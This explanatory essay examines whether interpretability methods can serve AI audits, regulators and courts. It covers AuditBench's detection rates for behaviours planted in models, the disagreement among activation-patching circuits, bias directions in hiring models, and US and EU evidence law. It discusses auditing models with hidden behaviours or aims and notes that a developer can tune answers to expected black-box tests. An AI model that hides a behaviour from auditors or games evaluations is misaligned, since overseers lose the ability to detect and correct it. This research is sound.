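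Karvonen and colleagues doubt that leads are very useful, because a capable language model can often guess them. They took four cases in which text translations had led researchers to the cause of a strange behaviour, including the unexpected Russian, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, the models' first three guesses included the correct cause at least 60% of the time. This objection is fair when somebody has already noticed the behaviour, but it applies less to cases like the hidden macro, where the problem could easily go unnoticed until a tool flagged it. Karvonen and colleagues accept that scanning many transcripts for such cases is a real use.

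Leads can also mislead an auditor. With honesty steering, the AuditBench agent followed so many false leads that its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The benchmark doesn't otherwise measure false alarms, since every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Before accusing a developer on the basis of ten guesses, an auditor would need to know how often the method produces a convincing accusation against a model with no hidden behaviour.

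When a tool finds nothing, there is no lead to test, and the auditor has to know how often the tool misses. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, and that the tool never raises a false alarm. On the easiest models in AuditBench, the best tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs. If the auditor's model were like those, one search that found nothing would lower the chance of a flaw to

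(0.10 × 0.134) ÷ (0.10 × 0.134 + 0.90) ≈ 1.5%

On the hardest models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. If the auditor's model were like those, the same silence would lower the chance only to

(0.10 × 0.778) ÷ (0.10 × 0.778 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

The auditor doesn't know which kind of model is in front of them, and a model with an accidental flaw may resemble neither.

Repeating a search with the same tool helps less than it might seem, because the runs tend to miss the same things. If each run had an independent 22.2% chance of finding the flaw, ten runs would all miss it only about 8% of the time (0.778¹⁰). The model that favoured Anthropic's staff went almost unnoticed in ordinary chat, and none of the five white-box tools helped, so an auditor who kept using them could have got many clean results from a model with a serious bias.

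## Whether two auditors would reach the same explanation

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and a provider could use an interpretability tool to write part of that documentation. A regulator could rely on that part only if a second auditor using the same tool on the same model would reach a compatible explanation.

### What the AI Act asks for

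The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* requires the documentation to cover "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices, what the system optimises for, and the technical measures that help people interpret its outputs.

The list does not mention activations, circuits or interpretability research. The provider of a résumé-scoring tool could probably describe its general logic by stating what information the model receives, what the provider trained it to predict, and how the score affects who gets an interview. The EU has postponed this duty, along with others.

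The Act also gives some people a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, this right applies when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system, such as an employer, must provide these, even though it may have no access to the model's weights.

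The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations of AI decisions must let people recognise and respond to a violation of their rights. BEUC wants the explanations to disclose, among other things, the system's purpose and the personal data it used. Most of this information would come from company records. A rejected applicant could challenge the decision after learning that the tool had penalised a career gap, but a list of the model layers involved would be little help.

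A provider can therefore satisfy both provisions without interpretability research. But Mahale sees it as the obvious source of technical evidence for Annex IV, and tested what would happen if a provider submitted a circuit as its explanation.

### How activation patching finds a circuit

Researchers often look for circuits with activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that it also goes by other names, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

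1. **Clean run.** Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. It should answer "Paris".
2. **Corrupted run.** Give it "The Colosseum is in". It should answer "Rome".
3. **Patched run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

If the answer moves back towards Paris, the component matters. To measure how far it moves, the analyst takes the model's raw score for "Paris" and subtracts its raw score for "Rome". Calling this difference D,

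share restored = (D patched − D corrupted) ÷ (D clean − D corrupted)

Suppose D is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The share restored is (2 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.75, so patching this one component brought back three-quarters of the lost preference for Paris.

The analyst repeats this for other components, or for the connections between them, and keeps the ones that matter most. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 32,491 connections by Mahale's count, so analysts often estimate their effects instead of running the model separately for each.

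Along the way, the analyst has to choose:

- how to corrupt the input, for example by swapping a word or adding random noise
- what to put in place of a removed component, such as zero, its average value or its value on another input
- how to score the change in the answer
- which search method to use
- how many connections to keep
- which prompts to test

The choice between adding random noise and swapping words can change the result. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the part of a larger GPT-2 model that recalls facts, the measured effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they added noise, but the peak was much weaker when they swapped words. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it would not normally reach, and they recommend swapping words.

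The replacement value also affects the explanation an auditor reaches. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked out 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that seemed important for answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero did almost nothing. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also did almost nothing. The neurons have nearly the same values whatever the question, so they probably carry no information about which city is right, though an auditor who only set them to zero might conclude that they store the model's knowledge of capitals.

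### One model and 15,840 analyses

Mahale measured the combined effect of such choices in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Anna".

All the settings came from published work, and combining them gave 18,480 possible analyses. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the analyst's cut-off. The other 7,561 produced a claim.

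A fixed program turned each circuit into the kind of statement a provider might file. The statement said which layers the behaviour mainly depended on and how many components the circuit involved:

| Size of circuit | Mainly early layers | Mainly middle layers | Mainly late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 477 | 269 | 2,153 |
| Moderate | 36 | 283 | 657 |
| Distributed | 3,107 | 90 | 489 |

If two analysts had each picked one of these analyses at random, their claims would have differed 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, made in only 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour was located in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it was in the late layers.

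The circuits had little in common either. The median pair had an overlap of about 4%, which Mahale measured by dividing the number of connections the two circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have about that overlap if they shared eight.

Mahale committed to the settings and the analysis plan before running the main study, so it is unlikely that convenient choices produced the result.

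### Calculating the disagreement

Mahale calls the chance that two analyses give different claims the flip rate. If there are N analyses, and n of them give a particular claim, then

flip rate = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all the claims) ÷ (N(N − 1))

Suppose ten analyses of a hiring model disagree about what mainly drives its scores. Four point to career gaps, three to education and three to addresses. The flip rate is

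1 − (4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2) ÷ (10 × 9) = 1 − 24 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.73

Mahale proposes that a provider should be able to file a claim only if

share of analyses giving the commonest claim ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerance for disagreement. The loosest tolerance in the study was 0.2, which requires a share of at least 0.8. The hiring example has a top share of 0.4 and GPT-2 small had 0.411, so both fail by a wide margin.

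Two auditors could still disagree fairly often about a claim that passed. If eight of the ten analyses pointed to career gaps and two to education, the top share would be 0.8, but the flip rate would still be 1 − (56 + 2) ÷ 90, or about 0.36. In a large set of analyses, a top share of 0.95 would lower the flip rate to about 0.1.

A regulator could require every analyst to make the same choices. Mahale found that fixing any one of them would not be enough:

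| Choice held fixed | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| How to score the answer | 59.4% |
| What replaces a removed component | 70.1% |
| Search method | 70.2% |
| Cut-off for the circuit | 70.7% |
| Corrupted input | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

Simpler claims differed less often. Mahale also wrote claims for people affected by a decision, as Article 86 might require. In the simplest version, there were only two possible claims, and 39.5% of pairs differed. If the two claims had been equally common, about 50% of pairs would have differed by chance.

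### How much depends on the size of the circuit

In the table of claims, a circuit's apparent location depends heavily on its size. About 84% of distributed circuits were mainly in early layers, while 74% of sparse ones were mainly in late layers. Some of the 73.2% is therefore a disagreement about how much of the model to include.

When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. The rate for random circuits of the same sizes was 42.3%, so the search methods find circuits that are more consistent than chance.

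The 27.5% average hides large differences, however:

| Connections in the circuit | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 45% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 57% |
| 5,000 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% |

The average disagreement is low partly because all the largest circuits led to the same claim. But a circuit of 10,000 connections includes almost a third of those in the model, so it explains very little. At every size below 5,000 connections, analyses reached different claims 34% to 58% of the time.

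Many of the smallest circuits were poor explanations. A third of the claims came from circuits with only 10 connections. Accuracy rose with circuit size from 51%, about the same as guessing between the two names, to 95%. A careful auditor might have avoided some of the disagreement by discarding the least accurate circuits. Discarding the smallest ones would not have solved the problem, though, because disagreement was at least as high at 1,000 and 2,000 connections as at 10.

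Mahale worked alone and studied one small, old model on one task. When the study appeared, Mahale had planned a repeat on a second small model but had not yet run it.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found similar instability in GPT-2 small and two versions of the newer Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks. They repeatedly drew new samples from the same data and searched for the circuit again. On average, two of the resulting circuits overlapped by 56%. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the overlap was about 80%. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, so Mahale's choice of a small model may not have exaggerated the problem.

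Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 80%. They caution that unstable results don't prove a model lacks a single correct circuit, because better methods might remove some of the noise.

### Whether different circuits do the same job

Two circuits can look different and still perform the same computation, so Mahale's analysts may have been describing different parts of one mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of unrelated words, sees the start of the sequence again and has to supply the next word. They searched separately for the circuits that handled rare words and common words, and found 75 circuits in five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

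Connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits for rare and common words had different connections, which might suggest two mechanisms. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections that appeared in most word groups did at least 99% as well as the full circuits.

Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow one rule after one cue and a different rule after another, and the method correctly found two mechanisms.

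Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits did not behave alike. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, but circuits with the same accuracy would often match by chance. After correcting for this, Mahale got a score of 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because so many of the circuits performed close to chance. Random outputs would also agree no more often than chance predicts, so that level of agreement reveals little about how the circuits work.

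The two studies are probably compatible. Makou and colleagues used the same search method on different inputs, and their circuits kept most of the full model's accuracy. Mahale also changed the method, and included many circuits that barely worked. Two auditors who follow the same good protocol might therefore find circuits that look different but do the same job. They have less reason to expect their circuits to do the same job if they each choose their own protocol.

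### Whether a model has one correct explanation

Even perfect methods might not lead to a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In it, they found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and an average of about 536 ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates.

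Larger networks had more explanations, and networks that had learned several tasks had fewer. A language model is far larger than any of these networks but also performs far more tasks, so the results don't show how many explanations it would have.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a simpler example. A model copies its input, either 0 or 1, to its output along two routes, A and B, and each route is enough on its own. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both predicts every output correctly. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are the same size.

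A researcher can settle this with another experiment, by forcing B to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, whereas a circuit containing only A would predict 0. Forcing A to 1 rules out a circuit containing only B in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both routes.

Language models can also have several circuits for one task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two circuits in GPT-2 that each completed the sentences about two people perfectly. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%.

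Both circuits passed the usual tests. Each could do the task alone, and removing either reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, even though most of the other circuit was still in place. An auditor who had found only the first circuit would have had good evidence that it was sufficient and necessary, and no hint that a second existed. Chen and colleagues found the second by penalizing their search for reusing connections from the first. Such a search might assemble a route that the full model uses very little, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits equally.

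Yavuz found alternatives among much smaller groups of neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from a Qwen model and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tried similar questions on three smaller models, picking 12 neurons for each question and testing all 4,096 possible subsets. In 28 cases, changing all 12 made the model prefer the wrong answer. In 17 of those, either of two groups with no neurons in common was enough to do this. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz treats this as exploratory.

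### When several explanations are acceptable

Two explanations can also differ because one describes the same circuit in more detail than the other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations therefore can't be unique. Auditors would have to agree on the level of detail before they could say whether their findings conflict.

In their study of small networks, Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what a model will do or lets people control it. An auditor who wants to know whether sex affects a hiring model's scores may not care which of two circuits carries the effect. But the choice matters if one circuit suggests that the model uses sex and the other that it uses only career gaps.

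To make predictions, an auditor needs to know whether a component has the same effect when something else in the model changes. Suppose patching component B raises a score from 1.0 to 1.5. If the auditor first changes component A, and patching B then raises the score from 0.4 to 0.9, the effect is still 0.5. If the score rises only from 0.4 to 0.5, the effect is 0.1, and the original measurement was a poor predictor of B's effect after A changed.

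Patching one component at a time generally can't distinguish these cases. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examined 185 runs in three models, the largest with about nine billion parameters. In 171 of them, patching two components together made the kind of interaction under study more than ten times as visible.

Kadu and colleagues also took two connected components from the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, changed the first, and measured the second's effect again. In the median run, that effect changed by only 2.6% of its typical size, and a repeat on 24 new prompts gave similar results. They call the finding exploratory because their comparison with other components was inconclusive. It is still encouraging, because it suggests that a circuit can support reliable predictions even if it isn't the only possible explanation.

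### Whether probes and concept directions are more consistent

Probes and concept directions might give more consistent results because auditors use them to answer narrower questions. An auditor can test whether a model represents an applicant's sex, and whether changing that representation changes the decision, without explaining everything else the model does. The auditor still has to choose the texts that define the concept, the layer to examine and how to remove the information.

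Two auditors could make different choices and get slightly different directions. In the earlier résumé model, whose activations have only two numbers, the first auditor might find the direction (0.6, 0.8). A second auditor, using different texts, might get averages of (4, 3) for women and (−4, −3) for men, which give the direction (0.8, 0.6). The two directions are close, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and identical directions would give 1.

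The auditors could still disagree about individuals:

| Résumé's activation | First auditor's reading | Second auditor's reading |
|---|---|---|
| (6, −2) | 3.6 − 1.6 = 2.0 | 4.8 − 1.2 = 3.6 |
| (6, −6) | 3.6 − 4.8 = −1.2 | 4.8 − 3.6 = 1.2 |

Both auditors place the first résumé on the women's side. They place the second on opposite sides, which could matter if that applicant had asked for an explanation.

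Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments are somewhat encouraging, because the directions they found for race and sex also worked on data unlike the texts used to find them. But this doesn't show that a second team would have found the same directions. How the directions were removed also mattered, as it does for circuits. Some models could give valid answers after the midpoint edit but not after ordinary ablation.

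Caution is also warranted with other tools. Sharkey and colleagues list the need for carefully chosen data among the open problems with probes. Lan and colleagues cite research showing that steering can work less well on unfamiliar inputs. In AuditBench, the same agent with the same sparse autoencoder found one model's hidden behaviour in only 8 of 16 runs.

In their work on unstable circuits, Méloux and colleagues call for similar tests of other interpretability techniques. A simple test for concept directions could have two teams each build a direction from their own texts, without seeing the other's, and remove it from the same hiring model. If both edits narrowed the gap between men and women by about the same amount, small differences between the directions would matter less.

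### Rules that could make explanations comparable

Lan and colleagues describe two contradictory peer-reviewed accounts, published in 2023 and 2024. A study reconciled them in 2025. A regulator who relied on either account before then would have had only part of the explanation.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, including those too small for a paper. Guidelines for auditors would grow out of these discussions, and a tracking system would record the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. Their early suggestions include:

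| Method | What can go wrong | What an auditor should check |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Researchers show only favourable examples | Results on random or complete data, including failures |
| Any | The method finds a pattern where none exists | Results on a random model or scrambled labels |
| Probes | A correlation looks like a cause | Whether an intervention changes the behaviour |
| Activation patching | The result depends on the corrupted input | How much the result varies across different kinds of prompts |
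| Sparse autoencoders | A feature misses some examples of its concept | How many examples it misses |
| Steering | It works less well on unfamiliar inputs | Results on varied benchmarks |

These checks would expose many weak claims, but they wouldn't specify which settings two auditors should use. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

Mahale proposes that each provider list the settings a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each. The provider would then run every combination, use published code to turn the results into claims, and report how many agreed. A regulator wouldn't have to decide which settings were correct.

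The plan's weakness is that the provider writes both the list and the claims. The provider could leave out settings that gave awkward results, or make a claim so vague that every analysis would support it. For example, the claim "The model uses the text of the résumé" would have a top share of 100% and explain nothing. A provider acting in bad faith can also make an explanation look innocent. Mahale cites earlier work showing that two common measures of an explanation's quality can be inflated without changing the explanation or the model's predictions.

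To prevent this, the regulator would need to set the question and the minimum list of settings before the provider ran any analysis. It could also require a minimum accuracy, so that circuits no better than guessing don't count for or against a claim.

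## What a regulator or court could accept

Even if two auditors agree about what a model is doing, their explanation has to prove something that matters in law. The parties in a US discrimination case have to prove different things at different stages, and a finding about a model's internals is useful at some of them and almost irrelevant at others.

### The stages of a disparate-impact case

For example, a company's résumé-scoring model might pass 50 of every 100 men but only 30 of every 100 women, and a rejected woman might sue under Title VII.

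The plaintiff has to show a significant disparity and identify the practice that caused it. She establishes the disparity by counting outcomes, and evidence from inside the model can't replace that count. It could, however, help her identify the practice. If her expert removes the model's representation of career gaps and the selection rate for women rises from 30% to 45% while the rate for men stays at 50%, the disparity falls from 20 percentage points to 5, so the treatment of career gaps explains three-quarters of it.

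Under the 1991 amendments to Title VII, a court can treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. A plaintiff could argue that a neural network fits this description. Better interpretability tools could make the plaintiff's case harder, because the employer could reply that an expert can now separate the parts.

The employer can then try to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, usually with a study comparing scores with later job performance. An internal finding shows what a score depends on, but not whether the score predicts good work. A court would learn more from both together. If the scores of 500 past hires had a correlation of 0.30 with their performance ratings, and it stayed at 0.30 after an expert removed the effect of career gaps, then the penalty for gaps would have added nothing to the prediction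 and would be hard to defend as necessary. But the study would cover only people the company hired, so it would leave out most of the applicants with the largest penalties.

If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed and that the employer refused to adopt it. An edited version of the same model is an obvious candidate. Karvonen and Marks used a general-knowledge test to measure how much their edit degraded the model, but a court would want to know whether the edited model still picked good employees.

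The edit might also target the wrong problem. Removing the model's representation of sex could leave the penalty for career gaps in place, so the women's pass rate might hardly change. An employer that rents a model through an online service could say that it had no edited version to adopt.

### What it adds to a disparate-treatment claim

Business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination, so evidence of disparate treatment is more damaging to an employer than evidence of disparate impact. The claimant must show that her sex caused the decision. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court said the ordinary test of causation is to change "one thing at a time" and see whether the outcome changes.

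A matched-input test does this from outside the model, and a jury could follow it easily. Removing a concept direction does something similar inside the model. The second method would add most when the input has no name to swap, or when an auditor needs to know why some other detail matters, as in Karvonen and Marks's experiment with alumni groups.

Internal evidence could also help a claimant rebut an employer's explanation. In many discrimination cases, the employer gives a legitimate reason for the decision, and the claimant tries to show that it is a pretext. If the employer says the model rejected her for lack of experience, but the model accepts the same résumé once an expert removes the model's internal representation of sex, the employer's reason is at best incomplete.

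None of this proves what the employer intended. A claimant could rely on *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), in which the Supreme Court held that an openly discriminatory policy is disparate treatment even without a malicious motive. The claimant would argue that adopting a model that marks women down is like adopting a written rule that does so. The employer would answer that a company knows its own written policies, but that it chose the model without knowing about any such rule. That answer is much weaker if the employer kept using the model after receiving an audit that showed the effect. An internal finding may therefore be stronger evidence of what the employer knew than of any intent in the model.

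### Whether the correction is itself lawful

An employer that finds such an effect might want to edit it out, but the edit uses information about race or sex. Some invented scores show why this could lead to another lawsuit. The company interviews everyone who scores above 70, and the model adds five points for men and subtracts five for women:

| Applicant | Score before the edit | Score after the edit | Effect of the edit |
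|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 67 | 72 | Gains an interview |
| Man | 73 | 68 | Loses an interview |

The man could argue that he lost his interview because of his sex. Title VII forbids employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or otherwise altering the results, on the basis of race or sex. The edit applies the same formula to everyone, but the size and direction of the change depend on how strongly the model represents each applicant as male or female. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion also supports his argument if the employer's purpose was to change the balance between groups.

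The employer would reply that his original score included five points he should never have had. The edit removes an influence that the law already forbids, much as covering the names on résumés would. It doesn't use a record of anyone's sex or give either group a bonus. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court also said that before employers use a test, they may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. New Haven, the employer in that case, acted only after people had taken the exam.

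The employer seems to have a stronger argument if it makes the edit before scoring anyone and aims only to give matched résumés the same decision. If it keeps adjusting the model until the impact ratio reaches 1, it is pursuing equal results, which the Office objects to. No court appears to have ruled on this kind of edit.

The edit also wouldn't always help the groups people expect. Most of the newer models in the hiring studies favoured women and Black candidates, so correcting them would benefit men and white candidates. Title VII protects them too, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof.

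### The test for expert evidence

Before a jury hears any of this evidence, the judge must decide whether to admit it. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* summarises the test for expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering the expert must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit in the rule that the party must show each point is more likely than not true.

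To decide whether a method is reliable, judges often use factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They are guides, and a method doesn't have to satisfy every one. Three kinds of internal evidence compare as follows:

| Factor | Probe that detects race | Edit that removes a race direction | Circuit said to explain decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be tested? | Yes, on labelled texts it has not seen | Yes, by running matched résumés through the edited model | Yes, by checking whether the circuit reproduces the decisions |
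| Error rate | Measurable for detecting race, but not a measure of discrimination | No established rate of wrongly implicating an unbiased model | No established rate; most pairs of analyses disagreed in Mahale's study |
| Standards | No agreed way to choose the texts or the layer | No agreed way to find or remove the direction | No agreed settings |
| Peer review | Large literature | Large literature on interventions, little on hiring | Large literature, with disputed findings |
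| General acceptance | Accepted as evidence that information is present | Interventions are accepted as better evidence of cause than probes; this use is new | The search methods are widely used, but many circuits are disputed |

A judge could reasonably admit a probe as evidence that a model detects race from a résumé without a name, but not as evidence that race affected a decision. The edit is more likely to be accepted as evidence that it did, especially if matched-input tests give the same result. A judge would probably be reluctant to accept a circuit as the full explanation of a hiring decision.

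Experts can make their evidence more likely to be accepted by claiming less. Instead of saying "This model rejects candidates through a racial-bias circuit", which is hard to defend, an expert could say "Removing this direction cut the number of decisions that changed with the name from 90 to 10 in 1,000 pairs", which the other side can check.

The method also has to fit the case, so the expert needs the version of the model that scored the applicant, with the same instructions and cut-off. If the vendor has replaced that version and kept no copy, even a perfect analysis of the current one might prove nothing about the old decision.

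### Where the rule on AI evidence stands

Rule 702 requires experts who rely on an AI tool to show that it is reliable. The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin argues that evidence law leaves a gap for other witnesses. For example, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

A proposed Rule 707 would extend the same requirements to machine output that a party offers without an expert. This could matter for interpretability because some interpretability tools are themselves AI models. A technician might offer a text translation of a model's activations, or an investigator agent's report, without being able to explain how reliable it is.

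Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Proskauer reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 was already enough, while others feared the cost of experts or thought the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to publish it for further comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

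The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether it needed the rule at all, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* explains. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The revised draft is still a useful guide to how judges might think. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the text and a note on how to apply it. The rule would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The note adds that judges should consider whether:

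- the training data represents the people involved in the case
- anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- the output can be reproduced or audited
- evaluators independent of the developer have examined the system, and have access to it
- the opposing party has enough information about how and why it works

The note advises judges to reject the evidence in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. But a party could still get it admitted by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing a low error rate in validation studies. By the same reasoning, a court might accept an activation-reading tool with a measured error rate more readily than a detailed circuit without one.

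### What the parties in *Mobley v. Workday* have obtained

Litigation is far from any of this. In the best-known US lawsuit over AI hiring, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring platform and every employer rejected him. He and other plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. The government has mostly left such claims to private plaintiffs. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, though it filed a brief supporting Mobley.

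The plaintiffs have asked for several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence sought | Result |
|---|---|
| Data on the group membership of people in Workday's bias evaluations | Workday said that it did not exist, and the court accepted this |
| A list of customers that used the AI features | Granted |
| Workday's bias-testing data, code and results | Refused |
| Customers' data on their applicants | Refused |
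| Workday's own reports to federal employment agencies | Granted |

*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute over the group data. Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025) covers the customer list. Workday had argued that two of its products used materially different scoring algorithms, so the plaintiffs could not represent everyone scored by either product. The judge left that question for later. Comparing the two algorithms' internals could provide relevant evidence.

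The most important ruling came on May 29, 2026. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the court held that attorney-client privilege protected the bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had curated the data to give legal advice, and the company had not submitted it to a regulator. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, adds that the ruling also covered the testing code and results, and that the district judge left the ruling in place in June.

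Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but the court found that this didn't waive the privilege. Houston Harbaugh warns companies that they could lose the protection if they use favourable results to defend themselves in court. It also advises them to separate testing done for legal advice from testing done for regulators. If companies follow this advice, outsiders may never see the most candid tests, and the same could happen with interpretability studies that lawyers commission.

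The plaintiffs could not get the customers' data from Workday for a different reason. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that Workday's customers own their content under its contract, so the court found that Workday did not control it. The plaintiffs could seek the data from the employers, but some of those they subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. The plaintiffs had also been slow to subpoena third parties. In January 2026 the judge noted that they had sent no such subpoenas, despite having had the customer list since October (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay*, 2026).

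The reports that Workday did have to hand over concern its own workforce. They are relevant because Workday uses its tools on its own applicants, and they may show what it knew about possible disparities. But an EEO-1 report counts employees, so it can't supply the selection rate needed to calculate an impact ratio.

These disputes have been about outcomes and records, not weights or activations. The privilege ruling would not necessarily block a request for the model itself. In discovery, parties can request any relevant evidence that is not privileged, whether or not it is admissible, if the request is proportionate to the case. A court could let an expert examine a model under a confidentiality order and decide later whether the findings met Rule 702. But plaintiffs who still lack basic applicant data would probably benefit more from that data than from access to the weights.

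### A lead, a sanction and an assurance

A regulator can use evidence that a court would exclude. It may need only a plausible reason to ask a company for records, and even an unreliable tool can supply one. But to fine the company, the regulator needs a finding that can survive an appeal.

The same audit result can justify an inspection but not a penalty. In a hypothetical test, an auditor's method flags 45 of 50 models with a planted bias and 5 of 50 models without one, for a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 100 of every 1,000 hiring tools are biased, the method would flag 90 of the biased tools and 90 of the 900 others. A flagged tool would then be only 50% likely to be biased, which is not enough to show that bias is more likely than not.

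If a large gap in a matched-input test had already made bias 50% likely, the same flag would raise that probability to 90%. This assumes that the two pieces of evidence don't fail for the same reasons.

Fifty clean models are also too few to measure the false alarm rate precisely. With five false alarms in 50, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 22%. For the auditor who began with 100 biased tools in 1,000, the chance that a flagged tool is biased could therefore be from 31% to 75%.

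Assurance that a harm is absent is harder still to give. The ratings below are judgements based on the experiments in earlier sections:

| Internal evidence | As a lead | To support a sanction | As assurance that a harm is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Good: cheap, and shows what the model can detect | Weak alone: the model may not use the information | Limited: a good probe that finds nothing is some evidence, for that concept only |
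| Concept edit | Fair: the auditor must already suspect the concept | Fair to good with matched-input tests: bears directly on causation | Weak: the model may use another route |
| Sparse autoencoder | Good: can suggest links nobody thought to test | Weak: labels can be wrong | Poor: features miss cases, and switching them off may change nothing |
| Circuit | Fair: suggests where to intervene | Poor for now: analysts often disagree | Poor: another circuit may do the same job |
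| Translation of activations into text | Good: can flag behaviour that the written output hides | Poor alone: invents details | Poor: nobody knows how much it misses |

A matched-input test can usually confirm or dismiss a lead about bias, but a safety regulator might not be able to do either with a lead about a hidden aim. A precaution doesn't require the same proof as a fine, so the regulator might then reasonably demand more monitoring or delay a release, though it would need a statute giving it that power.

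### Whether auditors should get white-box access

An auditor needs white-box access, or something close to it, to produce any of the evidence in that table. Casper and colleagues argue that serious audits should include such access, and interpretability is only one of their reasons.

An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model furthest towards a harmful answer, and repeat this until the model fails. This finds rare failures more efficiently than guessing. The auditor can also train the model further to bring out suppressed abilities. A developer that knows which black-box tests to expect can fix the model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying flaw, but this is harder when the auditor can examine the model's internals.

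These are stronger reasons for access than the record of interpretability tools so far. In AuditBench, which came out two years after Casper and colleagues' paper, the most successful tools needed only black-box access. A law that gave auditors the weights but only let them look for features would waste much of the benefit of access.

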